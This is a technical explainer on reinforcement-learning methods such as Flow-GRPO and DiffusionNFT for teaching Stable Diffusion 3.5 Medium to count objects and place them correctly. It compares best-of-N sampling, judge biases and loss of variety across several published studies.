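Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's ordinary sampler adds no noise after the start, so each noisy picture can lead to only one next picture. The bell-curve formula therefore does not apply to its steps, and the sampler cannot produce two different continuations of the same half-finished picture during training.

Liu and colleagues solved this in Flow-GRPO by adding noise at each step and removing a matching amount. If *h* is the amount by which *t* falls in one step and *v* is the velocity, the ordinary sampler subtracts *h* × *v* from the current image. Flow-GRPO computes

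next image = current image − *h* × [*v* + (σ² / 2*t*) × *n*] + σ√*h* × *z*.

Here *z* is a fresh array of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, σ sets how much noise to add, and

*n* = current image + (1 − *t*) × *v*

is the network's estimate of the noise already in the image. To see why, recall that the image is (1 − *t*) × picture + *t* × noise, and the velocity is noise − picture. Substituting these into the formula for *n* leaves only the noise.

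The extra term therefore removes some old noise to make room for the new. Suppose the estimate *n* is exactly right. The old noise has standard deviation *t*, and the extra term lowers this by σ²*h* / 2*t*. For small steps, its variance falls from *t*² to about *t*² − σ²*h*. The new noise has variance σ²*h*, so the total is *t*² again. (The ordinary part of the step still lowers the noise as before.)

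Liu and colleagues prove the general result without assuming a perfect estimate. With very small steps, the random sampler has the same marginals as the ordinary one, meaning that both produce the same distribution of noisy images at any given *t*. Individual paths differ, but making the sampler random should not change the model's success rate on "four giraffes".

The amount of noise follows

σ = *a* × √(*t* / (1 − *t*)),

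with *a* = 0.7. This gives σ = 2.1 at *t* = 0.9 but only 0.23 at *t* = 0.1, so most of the new noise arrives early, when the layout and the number of objects are still open. In tests on drawing text, training was slow with *a* = 0.1 and sped up as *a* rose to 0.7. Going up to 1.0 brought no further benefit, and still more noise spoiled the pictures so badly that none earned a reward.

Generating training pictures is slow, so Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps instead of 40. The pictures had blurred details and colours that drifted, but training ran more than four times as fast and reached the same final reward. The algorithm only requires a comparison of the pictures within a group, and a blurry picture can still have the right number of giraffes. After training, the model uses 40 steps and the ordinary sampler again.

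### From rewards to advantages

Flow-GRPO generates 24 pictures for each prompt and compares each one with the rest of its group. The result is called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation.

For example, a smaller group might have eight pictures for "a photo of four clocks", three of them correct. If a correct picture gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each correct picture has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each incorrect one has −0.375 / 0.484, or about −0.77. Training makes the steps that produced the correct pictures more probable and the steps that produced the others less probable.

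Flow-GRPO's actual counting reward gives partial credit. If the five incorrect pictures contain three, three, five, two and six clocks, the mean reward is 0.78 and the standard deviation is 0.195.

| Clocks in the picture | Number of pictures | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | +1.12 |
| 3 or 5 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.16 |
| 2 or 6 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.44 |

The near misses now have little effect, and training pushes hardest against the pictures that are furthest off.

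Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes. With all-or-nothing rewards, a single correct picture in a group of 24 has an advantage of +4.8, while each of the others has −0.21. Zhang and Liu's summary of the released settings suggests that the code may instead divide by a spread calculated over all prompts. The advantages would then keep their signs, but a rare success would not get this extra weight.

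### Changing the model

The same advantage applies to every step that led to a picture. For each step, the algorithm computes the ratio

ρ = probability under the current model / probability under the model that made the picture.

Training then maximizes the average, over all pictures and steps, of

min[ρ × *A*, clip(ρ, 1 − *c*, 1 + *c*) × *A*] − β × KL,

where *A* is the advantage, *c* is a small limit, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the stated range with the nearest end of it. For a good picture, raising ρ increases the objective until ρ reaches 1 + *c*, after which there is nothing more to gain. For a bad picture, lowering ρ helps until it reaches 1 − *c*. This prevents one batch of pictures from changing the model too much. According to Zhang and Liu, the released settings use a limit of only 0.0001.

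The last term is the KL penalty, with β = 0.04. Both models use bell curves of the same width, so the divergence at each step depends only on how far apart their centres are. Liu and colleagues' formula, with their choice of σ, simplifies to

KL for one step = (*h* / 2) × (*a*/2 + 1/*a*)² × ((1 − *t*) / *t*) × |trained velocity − base velocity|².

The factor (1 − *t*) / *t* is 1/9 at *t* = 0.9, near the start of denoising, and 9 at *t* = 0.1, near the end. The same change in velocity therefore incurs 81 times the penalty at the later point. This should leave the model fairly free to change the layout and the number of objects, while keeping its fine detail close to the base model's.

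Flow-GRPO puts all of these changes into a LoRA, as Yue and Vance did when they fine-tuned on counted crowds.

Liu and colleagues also tested simpler updates on groups of the same size, including fine-tuning on the best picture in each group and direct preference optimization with the best picture as preferred and the worst as rejected. Flow-GRPO outperformed both by a wide margin, even when the other methods regularly generated new pictures from the updated model. This resembles the string-function experiments, in which training only on correct answers barely helped. Using failures as well as successes seems to matter for pictures too.

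### Groups with no correct picture

As with language models, a group whose pictures all earn the same reward gives training nothing to compare. With an all-or-nothing reward, this happens whenever all the pictures fail. If each one succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* pictures contains no success is

(1 − *p*)^*G*.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with no success | Groups of 24 with no success |
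|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 79% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% |

At a success rate of 0.01, about 79% of groups of 24 would be wasted because they would contain no successes. The same share would be wasted at a success rate of 0.99, since those groups would contain no failures.

How often a prompt is repeated also affects whether training finds a rare success. Flow-GRPO's 50,000 training lines include 14,706 for counting, but these repeat only 160 different prompts. (GenEval's template allows 240 combinations of 80 objects and three numbers, and the test uses the other 80.) One pass through the lines would use each counting prompt about 92 times, with 24 pictures each time, for a total of about 2,200 pictures per prompt. At a constant success rate of 0.01, about 22 of those would be correct. The 20,588 position prompts, which ask for one object above, below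 or beside another, are all different, so each would get only 24 pictures. If successes are rare, those 24 could easily include none, and any improvement would have to come mostly from training on other prompts.

#### Partial credit

Partial credit makes wasted groups less common for counting. If the prompt asks for four clocks, a picture with three scores higher than a picture with one, even if no picture in the group has four. The model still learns nothing from a group in which every picture gets the same score, such as 24 pictures that each show two clocks and score 0.5.

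The reward is less helpful for position. Zhang and Liu found that the released code averages the credits for the parts of the prompt and gives either full credit or none for the arrangement.

| What the picture contains | Reward | Share of the base model's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Both objects once, arranged as asked | 1 | 15.7% |
| Both objects once, arranged differently | 0.75 | 24.3% |
| One object missing or doubled | 1/3 | 38.3% |
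| Two or more counting errors | 0 or less | 21.7% |

Suppose a prompt specifies one object to the right of another. A picture with the first object slightly to the left gets the same reward as a picture with it far to the left. If no picture in the group has it on the right, the rewards can still teach the model to draw both objects, but not where to put them.

The model may still learn something from prompts it never solves. Across all six GenEval skills, the base model failed all 32 attempts on 47 prompts, but on 45 of them its pictures earned at least two different rewards. Those differences gave training a signal, though not necessarily one that would teach the missing part of the task.

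### Noise the network cannot change

When every attempt fails, one remedy is to try more varied outputs. A language model can learn to do this because its network computes the probability of every next token, so training can make unlikely tokens more likely. In Flow-GRPO, the network computes only the centre of each bell curve. The experimenter sets the width of each curve through *a*, and the starting noise always comes from the same distribution. Zhang and Liu therefore conclude that the model cannot widen its search on a prompt where every sample fails.

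I think this is right about the noise but too strong about the search.

The network still determines how noise becomes a picture, and Zhang and Liu note that the variety of the pictures is not fixed. In principle, a network could learn to turn similar noises into very different layouts. But the reward does not encourage variety, and the update tends to reduce it, because making one successful path more probable also draws nearby noises toward the same picture.

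The fixed width is also a design choice. Liu and colleagues mention a text-to-speech method in which the network predicts both a centre and a width, but this required retraining the original model. It is much easier to raise *a*, draw larger groups or reword the prompt.

### Learning from finished pictures

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids computing the probabilities of individual steps and keeps only the finished pictures and their rewards. It adds noise to each picture, as in pretraining. It then trains the network to match the velocity *u* between the picture and the noise if the picture is good, and to move away from *u* if the picture is bad.

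For each picture, the method turns the reward into a weight

*q* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (reward − group's mean reward) / *Z*,

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where *Z* is a scaling constant. It then minimizes

*q* × |*v*⁺ − *u*|² + (1 − *q*) × |*v*⁻ − *u*|².

In the simplest setting, *v*⁺ is the new velocity and *v*⁻ is its reflection through the old velocity, so *v*⁻ = 2 × old velocity − new velocity.

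Suppose the old velocity and *u* are single numbers, 2 and 3. For a very good picture (*q* = 1), the best new velocity is 3, which matches *u*. For a very bad one (*q* = 0), it is 1, because the mirror image of 1 across 2 is 3. For an average picture (*q* = 0.5), it stays at 2. Zheng and colleagues found that training on the good pictures alone made the model collapse.

DiffusionNFT works with any sampler, including the ordinary one with no added noise. Different seeds make the pictures varied enough to compare, so Flow-GRPO needs a random sampler partly because of how it updates the model. But DiffusionNFT does not fix the problem of uninformative groups, because when all the rewards in a group are equal, every *q* is 0.5 and the rewards don't indicate how to change the model.

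Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT is up to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. They turned off guidance, which lowered the starting score. The same model scores 0.63 with guidance, so much of the rise restored performance that users could already get by turning it on.

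### Rewriting the prompt

*PromptRL* (2026) adds variety by having a language model reword each prompt, without changing its meaning, before the image generator uses it. Both models train together, so the language model learns which wordings lead to better images. Strong generators often produce nearly the same image for a given prompt whatever the seed, and rewording partly restores the variety that reinforcement learning needs. It also addresses the risk that a generator overfits to the exact phrasing of its training prompts and does badly on paraphrases.

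*PromptRL* reports a GenEval score of 0.97, using about half as many generated pictures as training the image generator alone. Training both the image generator and the model that writes its prompts seems to be important. RePrompt, an earlier method that trained only the prompt-writing model, raised the score of FLUX.1-dev from 0.66 to 0.76.

Rewriting the prompt could help if some descriptions of four clocks produce the right count more often than others. It is less promising for larger numbers, since Yue and Vance found that rewording hardly helped Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draw the right number of objects above ten.

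### Following the slope of the reward

All of these methods use only the reward's score, not how it was calculated. A different family, which includes ReFL and DRaFT, differentiates through the sampler. These methods calculate how a small change in the picture would change the reward, then work backward through the sampler to find how the network should change. A model can learn from a single failed picture this way, because the calculation gives a direction for improvement without a better picture for comparison.

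The reward has to change smoothly with the picture, but an object count does not. Making one pixel slightly darker almost never changes the number of clocks a detector finds, so the count's slope is zero nearly everywhere. A developer could use the sum of the detector's confidences instead, but, as with NumBench's scores, that sum can be right when the count is wrong. Working backward through many steps also takes a lot of memory and risks numerical instability, so Fan and colleagues chose not to do it.

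*FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these approaches on a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium adapted to generate pictures in a few steps. Methods that followed the slope of the reward worked best when the slope was available and practical to compute. Otherwise, methods based on DiffusionNFT generally reached high rewards in relatively few rounds of training. DiffusionNFT is therefore the more natural choice when the reward is an exact count from a detector, which has no usable slope.

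### What the headline scores measure

The reported GenEval scores are close together.

| Method | Main change to the procedure | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | Adds noise to each step and compares groups of pictures | 0.95 |
| TempFlow-GRPO | Divides the credit for a picture differently among its steps | 0.97 |
| PromptRL | Trains a language model to rewrite the prompts | 0.97 |
| DiffusionNFT | Adds noise to finished pictures and learns from those | 0.98 |

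*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that TempFlow-GRPO took 3,800 training steps, compared with 5,600 for Flow-GRPO. It also reports that AWM, which weights the ordinary pretraining loss by each picture's advantage, matches Flow-GRPO while training 8 to 24 times as fast.

These scores are weak evidence of which method is best for counting. GenEval gives equal weight to six skills, so a gain of 30 points in counting adds only 5 points to the total. The difference between 0.95 and 0.98 could come entirely from an 18-point gain in a skill other than counting. Differences this small could also come from errors by GenEval's detector, which Flow-GRPO also uses for its reward.

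## What the training adds: counting compared with spatial position

Flow-GRPO's GenEval score of 0.95 is an average over six skills. Zhang and Liu looked at each skill separately. For each of GenEval's 553 prompts, none of which is in the Flow-GRPO training set, they generated 32 pictures with the base model and 32 with the trained one, using the same starting noises for both. A picture passed only if it contained exactly the requested number of every object.

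| Skill | Base model, 1 sample | Trained model, 1 sample | Base model, 32 samples | Trained model, 32 samples | Base samples that match one trained sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 84% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 95% | 99% | 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 94% | 99% | 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 89% | 96% | 97% | 5 |
| Position | 16% | 94% | 69% | 100% | more than 128 |
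| Two coloured objects | 37% | 79% | 90% | 98% | 8 |

The trained model is right 94% of the time on both counting and position. The base model solved 79 of the 80 counting prompts at least once in 32 samples, but on position prompts, such as "a photo of a dog right of a tie", it failed 31 out of 100. Even with 128 samples per prompt, it solved only 89% of the position prompts, fewer than the trained model solves with one sample.

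If every counting prompt had a 55% success rate, four base samples would have been enough to reach 94%. It took eight because some counting prompts are much harder than others.

### Telling sharpening from unlocking

Zhang and Liu call a skill sharpened if 32 or fewer samples from the base model match one from the trained model and training raises pass@32 by no more than two points. They call it unlocked if 32 base samples are not enough to match one trained sample, and mixed in all other cases. By this rule, training unlocked position and sharpened counting, colours and the two skills that only require drawing the right objects. Drawing two coloured objects is mixed because pass@32 rose by eight points.

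Another sign is whether a prompt's success rate after training depends on its rate before.

| Correct pictures from the base model, out of 32 | Trained model's success rate, position prompts | Trained model's success rate, all other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 31% |
| 1–2 | 91% | 44% |
| 3–8 | 97% | 82% |
| 9–16 | 95% | 93% |
| 17–32 | 100% | 97% |

Outside position, prompts that the base model rarely solved stayed harder after training. On position prompts the starting point made almost no difference.

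Reweighting could still explain this flat pattern, but it would take a very large increase in the odds of success to bring every prompt close to 100%. For the 31 position prompts with zero coverage, Zhang and Liu drew another 96 base samples each, and 56 of those 2,976 pictures (1.9%) were correct. Going from 1.9% to 93% multiplies the odds of success by about 700, compared with about 13 for counting's rise from 55% to 94%.

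The extra samples also serve as a necessary control. With them, the base model solved 20 of the 31 prompts at least once, so it could already solve most of them, though rarely. On the 11 it still had not solved after 128 tries, the trained model was right 92% of the time.

The label "sharpened" is little evidence of what reinforcement learning can do for counting, because the base model left almost no counting prompts for training to unlock. GenEval's counting prompts are for two, three or four objects, and the base model failed on only one, "four benchs" (the template's spelling). It solved even that one 3 times in 128, and the trained model solved it 29 times in 32. A user with a good way to choose among the base model's images could have had most of the improvement without any training. Using the reward's own detector to choose among eight base samples recovers 90% of the gain on the five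 skills other than position, but only 41% of the gain on position.

### Reweighting and transfer between prompts

The base model's failures on position mostly came from arranging the objects wrongly. When asked for a dog to the right of a tie, it usually drew a dog wearing a tie. On the 31 zero-coverage prompts, it drew both objects in 28% of its pictures, but arranged them as asked in only 5% of those. The trained model arranged them correctly 98% of the time.

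Zhang and Liu explain the difference between counting and spatial position by two effects of the same training. One is reweighting within a prompt, which makes more starting noises produce pictures like the successful ones. It cannot teach an arrangement that no picture in the group has.

The other is transfer between prompts through the parameters they share. Suppose a training step on prompt A changes the parameters slightly. Its effect on a picture y for prompt B is approximately

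change in log-probability of y ≈ η × (gradient for y on prompt B) · (gradient of the reward on prompt A),

where η is the step size. Each gradient lists how much, and in which direction, every parameter would have to move to make y more likely or to raise the reward. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the lists mostly agree, a success on prompt A also makes y more likely, even if the model has never produced y.

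On this account, training can unlock an ability only if many prompts fail for the same reason, the base model sometimes succeeds on such prompts, and training includes enough of them. Spatial position met all three conditions. The base model seems to give too little weight to words such as "left", but it was still right 16% of the time, and position prompts made up 41% of the training lines. This resembles the string-function experiments, where the model practiced on pairs of functions that it sometimes solved and could then solve much deeper problems.

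Transfer must account for some of the sharpening too. None of the test prompts was in the training set, so every gain in the table carried over from training on other prompts. The training set had no single-object prompts, yet success on them rose from 84% to 98%.

The account is plausible, but Zhang and Liu did not measure whether the gradients for different position prompts agree. We also cannot tell from the released model why counting and position behaved differently. Counting had a smaller share of the training lines, far fewer distinct prompts and almost no room for improvement in pass@32, and any of these could have contributed to the difference.

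### Training without some of the objects

Zhang and Liu also trained their own models on prompts that used only 60 of GenEval's 80 object types. In one run, the model trained on several skills but generated only 14,000 pictures. Even this small amount of training raised its success rate on counting prompts with the 20 object types left out of training from 55% to 65%, while pass@32 stayed at 100%.

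A longer run practised only position. The table shows its success rate on prompts that the base model had failed 32 times.

| Training pictures generated | Both objects practised (13 prompts) | One or both objects held out (33 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 3% | 2% |
| 44,000 | 14% | 5% |
| 64,000 | 23% | 7% |
| 78,000 | 45% | 13% |
| 95,000 | 41% | 13% |

After 26,000 pictures, these rates were hardly above the base model's, but the success rate over all position prompts had already risen from about 16% to 24%. Sharpening therefore came before coverage of the hardest prompts, and that coverage came sooner for objects the model had practised placing.

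Practising the objects mattered more than practising the exact prompt, which supports transfer between prompts. Among the prompts with two practised objects, 50 were in the training set and nine were not, and after 78,000 pictures the model was right 53% of the time on both groups. Training had used each prompt only about once, so the model could not have memorized a good picture for each.

However, the model improved more slowly on the held-out objects, so it had not simply learned what "left of" means. Zhang and Liu suggest that it built up the general skill from corrections to particular objects. Their evidence is one training run on one graphics card, and they do not know why progress stopped after 78,000 pictures. The released Flow-GRPO model, which trained on all 80 object types and for much longer, solves the same two groups of prompts 94% and 84% of the time.

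### What changes without the KL penalty

If a failure depends on how the model interprets one word, successes on other prompts should not help much, and the KL penalty should make that interpretation harder to change. Zhang and Liu tested this with a second released model, which Liu and colleagues had trained without the penalty.

The clearest case is "a purple bear". The base model drew a purple toy, which the detector labeled as a teddy bear and rejected. The model trained with the penalty also failed all 32 times, while the model trained without it drew a purple animal and passed all 32 times. "A brown orange" likewise went from 0 to 31 correct because the model began to draw a dried slice.

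These successes are odd, though many people would accept a purple toy bear. The model had partly learned what the detector accepts. It had also drifted in ways the reward did not measure. Every picture took on the same pale background, and different starting noises led to almost identical compositions. On ten of the 553 prompts, it scored more than ten points below the base model, compared with one prompt for the model trained with the penalty. For "a cow and a horse", the base model was right 9 times in 32, the model with the penalty 30 times, and the model without it 3 times.

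Both results fit the prediction, but the change in interpretation appears in only a handful of prompts, and the two training runs may have differed in other ways. The penalty hardly affected counting, with single-sample success at 96% without it and 94% with it.

### How many base samples one trained sample is worth

In practice, a user who draws eight pictures still has to find the correct one. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, measured how much this matters by comparing the same released Flow-GRPO model with best-of-N from the base model. The exchange rate is the smallest number of base samples whose chosen picture is correct as often as one trained sample:

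exchange rate = smallest N for which best-of-N accuracy ≥ trained model's single-sample accuracy.

Bhatnagar wrote 398 new prompts. 258 were for harder combinations of objects that the reward's detector can recognize, such as "three books and four bottles". The other 140 used objects that it can't recognize, such as crowns and pretzels. A picture passed only if a detector and a model that answers questions about the picture both accepted it.

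A single trained sample passed 68.0% of the time, compared with 41.2% for a single base sample. With a perfect picker, which always selects a passing picture if there is one, the exchange rate was 7.5 base samples per trained sample (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). The rate was 3.9 for prompts that did not mention position. For position prompts, even 32 base samples were not enough to match one trained sample.

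A perfect picker requires the judges' verdicts in advance, which makes it unusable in practice, so Bhatnagar also tested a real one. InternVL3.5-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, chose the picture that best matched the prompt. When it chose from 16 base-model pictures, its choice passed 58.8% of the time. At least one of the 16 passed for 75.6% of the prompts, so the picker often missed a good one. Using it to choose from 16 of the trained model's pictures raised that model's success rate to 77.8%.

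People then judged the chosen pictures without knowing which model made them. The table gives the base model's lead over one trained sample in percentage points, so a negative number means the trained model did better.

| How the base model's picture was chosen | All prompts | Without position | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter picker, 16 samples, first check | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
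| The same picker, new samples, second check | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38-billion-parameter picker, 16 samples | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| The two automatic judges, 8 samples | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| A person, 8 samples | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

The overall result depends on the picker, but the contrast between position and everything else holds whichever picker is used. The last row probably overstates the base model's performance a little, because a person looked through up to eight of its pictures and stopped at the first acceptable one, which gave more chances for a mistake to raise its score.

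Best-of-16 takes about 16 times as much computing per prompt as one sample from the trained model, so training can save computing for a service that handles many prompts. Bhatnagar estimates that training for 2,000 GPU-hours, roughly what Flow-GRPO needed, saves more computing than it uses after about 267,000 prompts.

#### Counting one type of object and two

Three kinds of prompt in this study test counting.

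| Prompt asks for | Base model, 1 sample | Base model, best-of-16 with the 8B picker | Trained model, 1 sample | Exchange rate with a perfect picker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of a known object | 12.0% | 38.8% | 54.0% | 8.5 |
| A number of an unfamiliar object | 48.1% | 79.5% | 91.8% | 15.3 |
| Numbers of two known objects | 9.9% | 35.4% | 16.1% | 1.7 |

The improvement carried over to objects that the reward's detector cannot recognize, which is good evidence that the model had not just learned to score well with that detector. People accepted the trained model's pictures for all 26 of these prompts in the first check and for 25 in the second. The improvement also seems to have carried over from two, three and four objects to five, although there were only 18 prompts with five objects.

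The gain in counting hardly carried over to prompts with two numbers. A model that draws one requested number correctly 94% of the time should get two right about 88% of the time if its errors are independent. The trained model got both right 16.1% of the time. People accepted slightly more of its pictures, 18.3%, but they accepted 36.7% of the base model's best-of-16 pictures, a lead of 18 points for the base model. The second check found the same lead, which remained statistically clear after a correction for testing many types of prompt.

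Bhatnagar suggests this may be because no Flow-GRPO training prompt specified numbers for two types of object, but did not test it. That explanation would fit the experiments on nested functions and data structures, where training on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences of them. Here, sampling from the base model and picking the best image works better than training and takes less compute, since two samples and a perfect picker are enough to match the trained model.

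### Why the judges err in opposite directions

In the first human check, the trained model came out 5.5 points ahead. On the same pictures, it was 10.8 points ahead according to the detector judge and 0.5 points behind according to the question-answering judge. The results differ because of which pictures each judge gets wrong.

| | Best-of-16 from the base model | One trained sample |
|---|---|---|
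| Correct, according to people | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Correct pictures that the detector judge accepts | 78.9% | 89.7% |
| Incorrect pictures that the detector judge accepts | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| Correct pictures that the question-answering judge accepts | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Incorrect pictures that the question-answering judge accepts | 34.7% | 18.8% |

The detector judge therefore gives best-of-16 a score of

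0.704 × 0.789 + 0.296 × 0.136 ≈ 0.60,

and the trained model a score of

0.759 × 0.897 + 0.241 × 0.094 ≈ 0.70.

It widens the gap mainly by rejecting too many of the base model's correct pictures. The same calculation for the question-answering judge gives about 0.77 for both, because that judge accepts too many of the base model's incorrect pictures.

The detector judge works much like the reward. It finds each object and then checks its colour, and most of its bias comes from the colour check. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to draw colours that are easy for such checks to classify. The judge shared its colour classifier with the reward, but much of the bias remained when Bhatnagar replaced that classifier with one that another group had trained. The official GenEval code was biased in the same direction.

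The question-answering judge has the same weakness as the picker. Out of 16 pictures, the picker chooses the one that a model of this kind rates as most correct. If that picture is wrong, such models probably miss its mistake, so a similar judge tends to miss it too. A judge can therefore be accurate on random pictures and still score selected ones too high. A judge from a different family of models and one four times as large also scored selected pictures too high.

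The detector's miscounting had a smaller effect. In the first check, the detector rejected nine correct best-of-16 pictures and two correct trained-model pictures because it miscounted. Zhang and Liu's results for both counting and position also rely on the detector that supplied the reward, so they may somewhat overstate the gains. The gap on position is far too large for such an overstatement to explain, and people also saw the gap.

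### Prompts that only the trained model solved

Bhatnagar gave the base and trained models up to 128 tries at the hard prompts and had a person check every prompt that only one of them seemed to solve. The trained model alone solved 20 prompts, and the base model alone solved three. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved 10 of those 20.

Thirteen of the 20 prompts mention a position, including eight of the 10 that stayed unsolved. A typical one is "a green laptop left of a pink pizza", which also requires unusual colours. Five of the 20 are counting prompts, and the base model eventually solved four of them:

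- five teddy bears
- four handbags and four bowls
- three books and four bottles
- four cakes and three chairs

The base model did not solve "three oranges and four apples" in 1,024 tries, though its success rate could still be up to about 0.3%. The person checked only pictures that the automatic judges had accepted, so the base model may also have solved more prompts than were counted. There is therefore almost no evidence that, for counting up to five, training let the model produce pictures the base model could not. But a prompt that works once in several hundred tries is close to useless to a user, and training made some of these prompts practical.

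Training also multiplied the odds of success by different factors on different prompts, averaging about six. If the average factor had applied to every prompt, the trained model would have been right 61.5% of the time instead of 68.0%. Random variation cannot explain most of the differences between prompts. The gains were larger where the base model was weaker, which a single reweighting factor would not produce.

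To find out when the training acts, Bhatnagar switched between the trained and base models partway through denoising, on 33 prompts where training had produced large gains. When the trained model took the first 8 of the 40 steps and the base model finished the picture, 89% of the gain remained. When the order was reversed, 30% remained. Yue and Vance likewise found that the number in a prompt affects the picture almost entirely in the first ten steps, so the training acts before the number of objects is settled.

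### Less variety

If more starting noises lead to pictures like the successful ones, the pictures for a prompt should become more alike. Zhang and Liu measured this with DINOv2, a network that summarizes an image's content as a list of numbers. The average distance between pictures for the same prompt fell from 0.36 to 0.24.

Some of that could be because there were fewer mistakes, since there are many ways to get a picture wrong. But the correct pictures also became more alike. On the counting prompts where both models had at least three correct pictures out of eight, the distance between correct pictures fell from 0.34 to 0.20. Only eight prompts qualified, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the distance also fell for every other skill.

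Bhatnagar found the same on the new prompts, using a score that estimates how many clearly different pictures a set contains. For a set of 32 pictures, the score was 4.3 for the base model and 3.1 for the trained model. The pictures showed no sign of becoming uglier, as both models scored about 5.4 on an automatic aesthetic scale from 1 to 10.

The model trained without the KL penalty passed 58.1% of the time on these prompts, compared with 68.5% for the model trained with it. Most of the gap came from prompts that did not mention position. The two models had been about equal on GenEval's own prompts, so the drift did more damage on prompts further from the training set.

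### When both models draw many samples

The exchange rate compares many base samples with one trained sample. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, instead gave both models the same number of samples, up to 128. They trained models on the GenEval reward, or downloaded ones already trained on it, and tested them on GenEval 2. For each prompt they kept the picture with the highest Soft-TIFA score, which combines the judge's confidence that the picture matches each part of the prompt. The last column shows their own training method.

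| Samples per prompt | Base model | Flow-GRPO | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| 8 | 0.419 | 0.441 | 0.462 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.700 |

Flow-GRPO started ahead, but the base model caught up at around 32 samples and then overtook it. Three other reinforcement-learning methods, including DiffusionNFT, also fell behind their base model. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern in mathematics.

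Wang and Ying explain it by looking at the whole range of scores a model gets on a prompt. Let Q(u) be the score that a share u of its pictures fall below, so Q(0.5) is the median. The trained model's lead with N samples is then the average over prompts of

∫ [Q_trained(u) − Q_base(u)] × N × u^(N−1) du,

with u running from 0 to 1. For N = 1 the weight N × u^(N−1) is the same everywhere, so every part of the range counts equally. For N = 128 nearly all the weight is at the top, and the best picture comes from the top 1% of the range about 72% of the time. Training raised the typical scores on GenEval 2 but lowered the very best ones, so its advantage disappeared as N grew.

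In Bhatnagar's tests, the base model did not overtake the trained one. When the best image was always picked from 32 samples per model, the trained model still led by 11.8 points over all prompts. With 128 samples each, it led by 14.1 points on the hard prompts. The prompts may explain why these results differ from those on GenEval 2. Bhatnagar's followed the templates used in training, while GenEval 2's are longer and worded differently. On the longest GenEval 2 prompts, training barely improved single-sample results and made best-of-128 results worse.

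The scoring also differs. Soft-TIFA gives partial credit, so a higher best score does not always mean the model solved more prompts. When the same model picks the best picture and judges it, its mistakes can raise the score as N grows. Wang and Ying repeated the test with different models as picker and judge, and the base model still overtook Flow-GRPO. But the picker and the judge were both question-answering models, and nobody checked the chosen pictures by hand.

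Reinforcement learning does not always cause the reversal. Ordinary training rewards each picture for its own score. The alternative method, quantile utility policy optimization (QUPO), rewards a picture for how much it improves the expected best of k pictures, combined over values of k from 1 to 16, so excellent but rare pictures get more credit. With QUPO, the trained model stayed ahead at 128 samples, though only by 0.015. When Wang and Ying used the same method with k = 1 alone, the model again fell behind.

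### Other models and other rewards

A few results suggest that these patterns extend beyond Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Bhatnagar repeated the main comparison with FLUX.1-dev and found an exchange rate of 6.4 with a perfect picker. Best-of-16 with the ordinary picker scored 8.1 points below one trained sample, mostly because of position prompts. No person checked these pictures, however. Wang and Ying tested BAGEL, which works with both text and images. Training improved its single samples on GenEval 2, but the untrained version scored higher when each version drew 64 samples (0.717 against 0.689).

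All of this counting evidence comes from models trained with GenEval's reward, and other rewards gave different results. Zhang and Liu found that training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw requested text raised its single-sample success from 19% to 64% and its pass@32 from 79% to 97%, so training both sharpened existing abilities and unlocked new ones. In Wang and Ying's tests, the advantage from training to draw text shrank as the number of samples grew but did not reverse. The advantage from training with a reward that predicts which pictures people will prefer stayed about the same.

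The object counts in these tests are also small. GenEval stops at four, and Bhatnagar stopped at five because the automatic judges could not count six or seven objects reliably enough. GenEval 2 goes up to seven, but Wang and Ying report its scores for whole prompts, not for counting alone.

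## Counts larger than the base model can follow

The base model solves nearly all requests for two, three or four objects within 32 tries, so reinforcement learning has almost no ability to add there. Larger numbers are harder. Yue and Vance used a detector to count the objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures. The number was exactly right in 81% of pictures for requests of two, 51% for four, 13% for six, 2% for ten, and none of the 144 pictures for twenty.

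A model that produces no correct pictures in 144 attempts could still have a success rate as high as about 2%, but at that rate 62% of groups of 24 pictures would contain no correct one. With partial credit, pictures in those groups can still earn different rewards, but the differences shrink as the requested number grows. One extra object lowers Flow-GRPO's counting reward by 0.25 when the request is for four objects and by only 0.05 when it is for twenty.

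The judge also becomes less accurate as the counts grow. Suppose its count of a crowd has a random error with a standard deviation of two objects. For a request of 20, it would score a picture with 20 objects above one with 17 about 75% of the time, and above one with 19 only about 54% of the time. Random errors average out over many groups, but a consistent undercount, which is the usual mistake in crowds, does not. If a detector misses a fifth of the objects, a picture with 25 gets the top score for a request of 20, so training would teach the model to draw 25.

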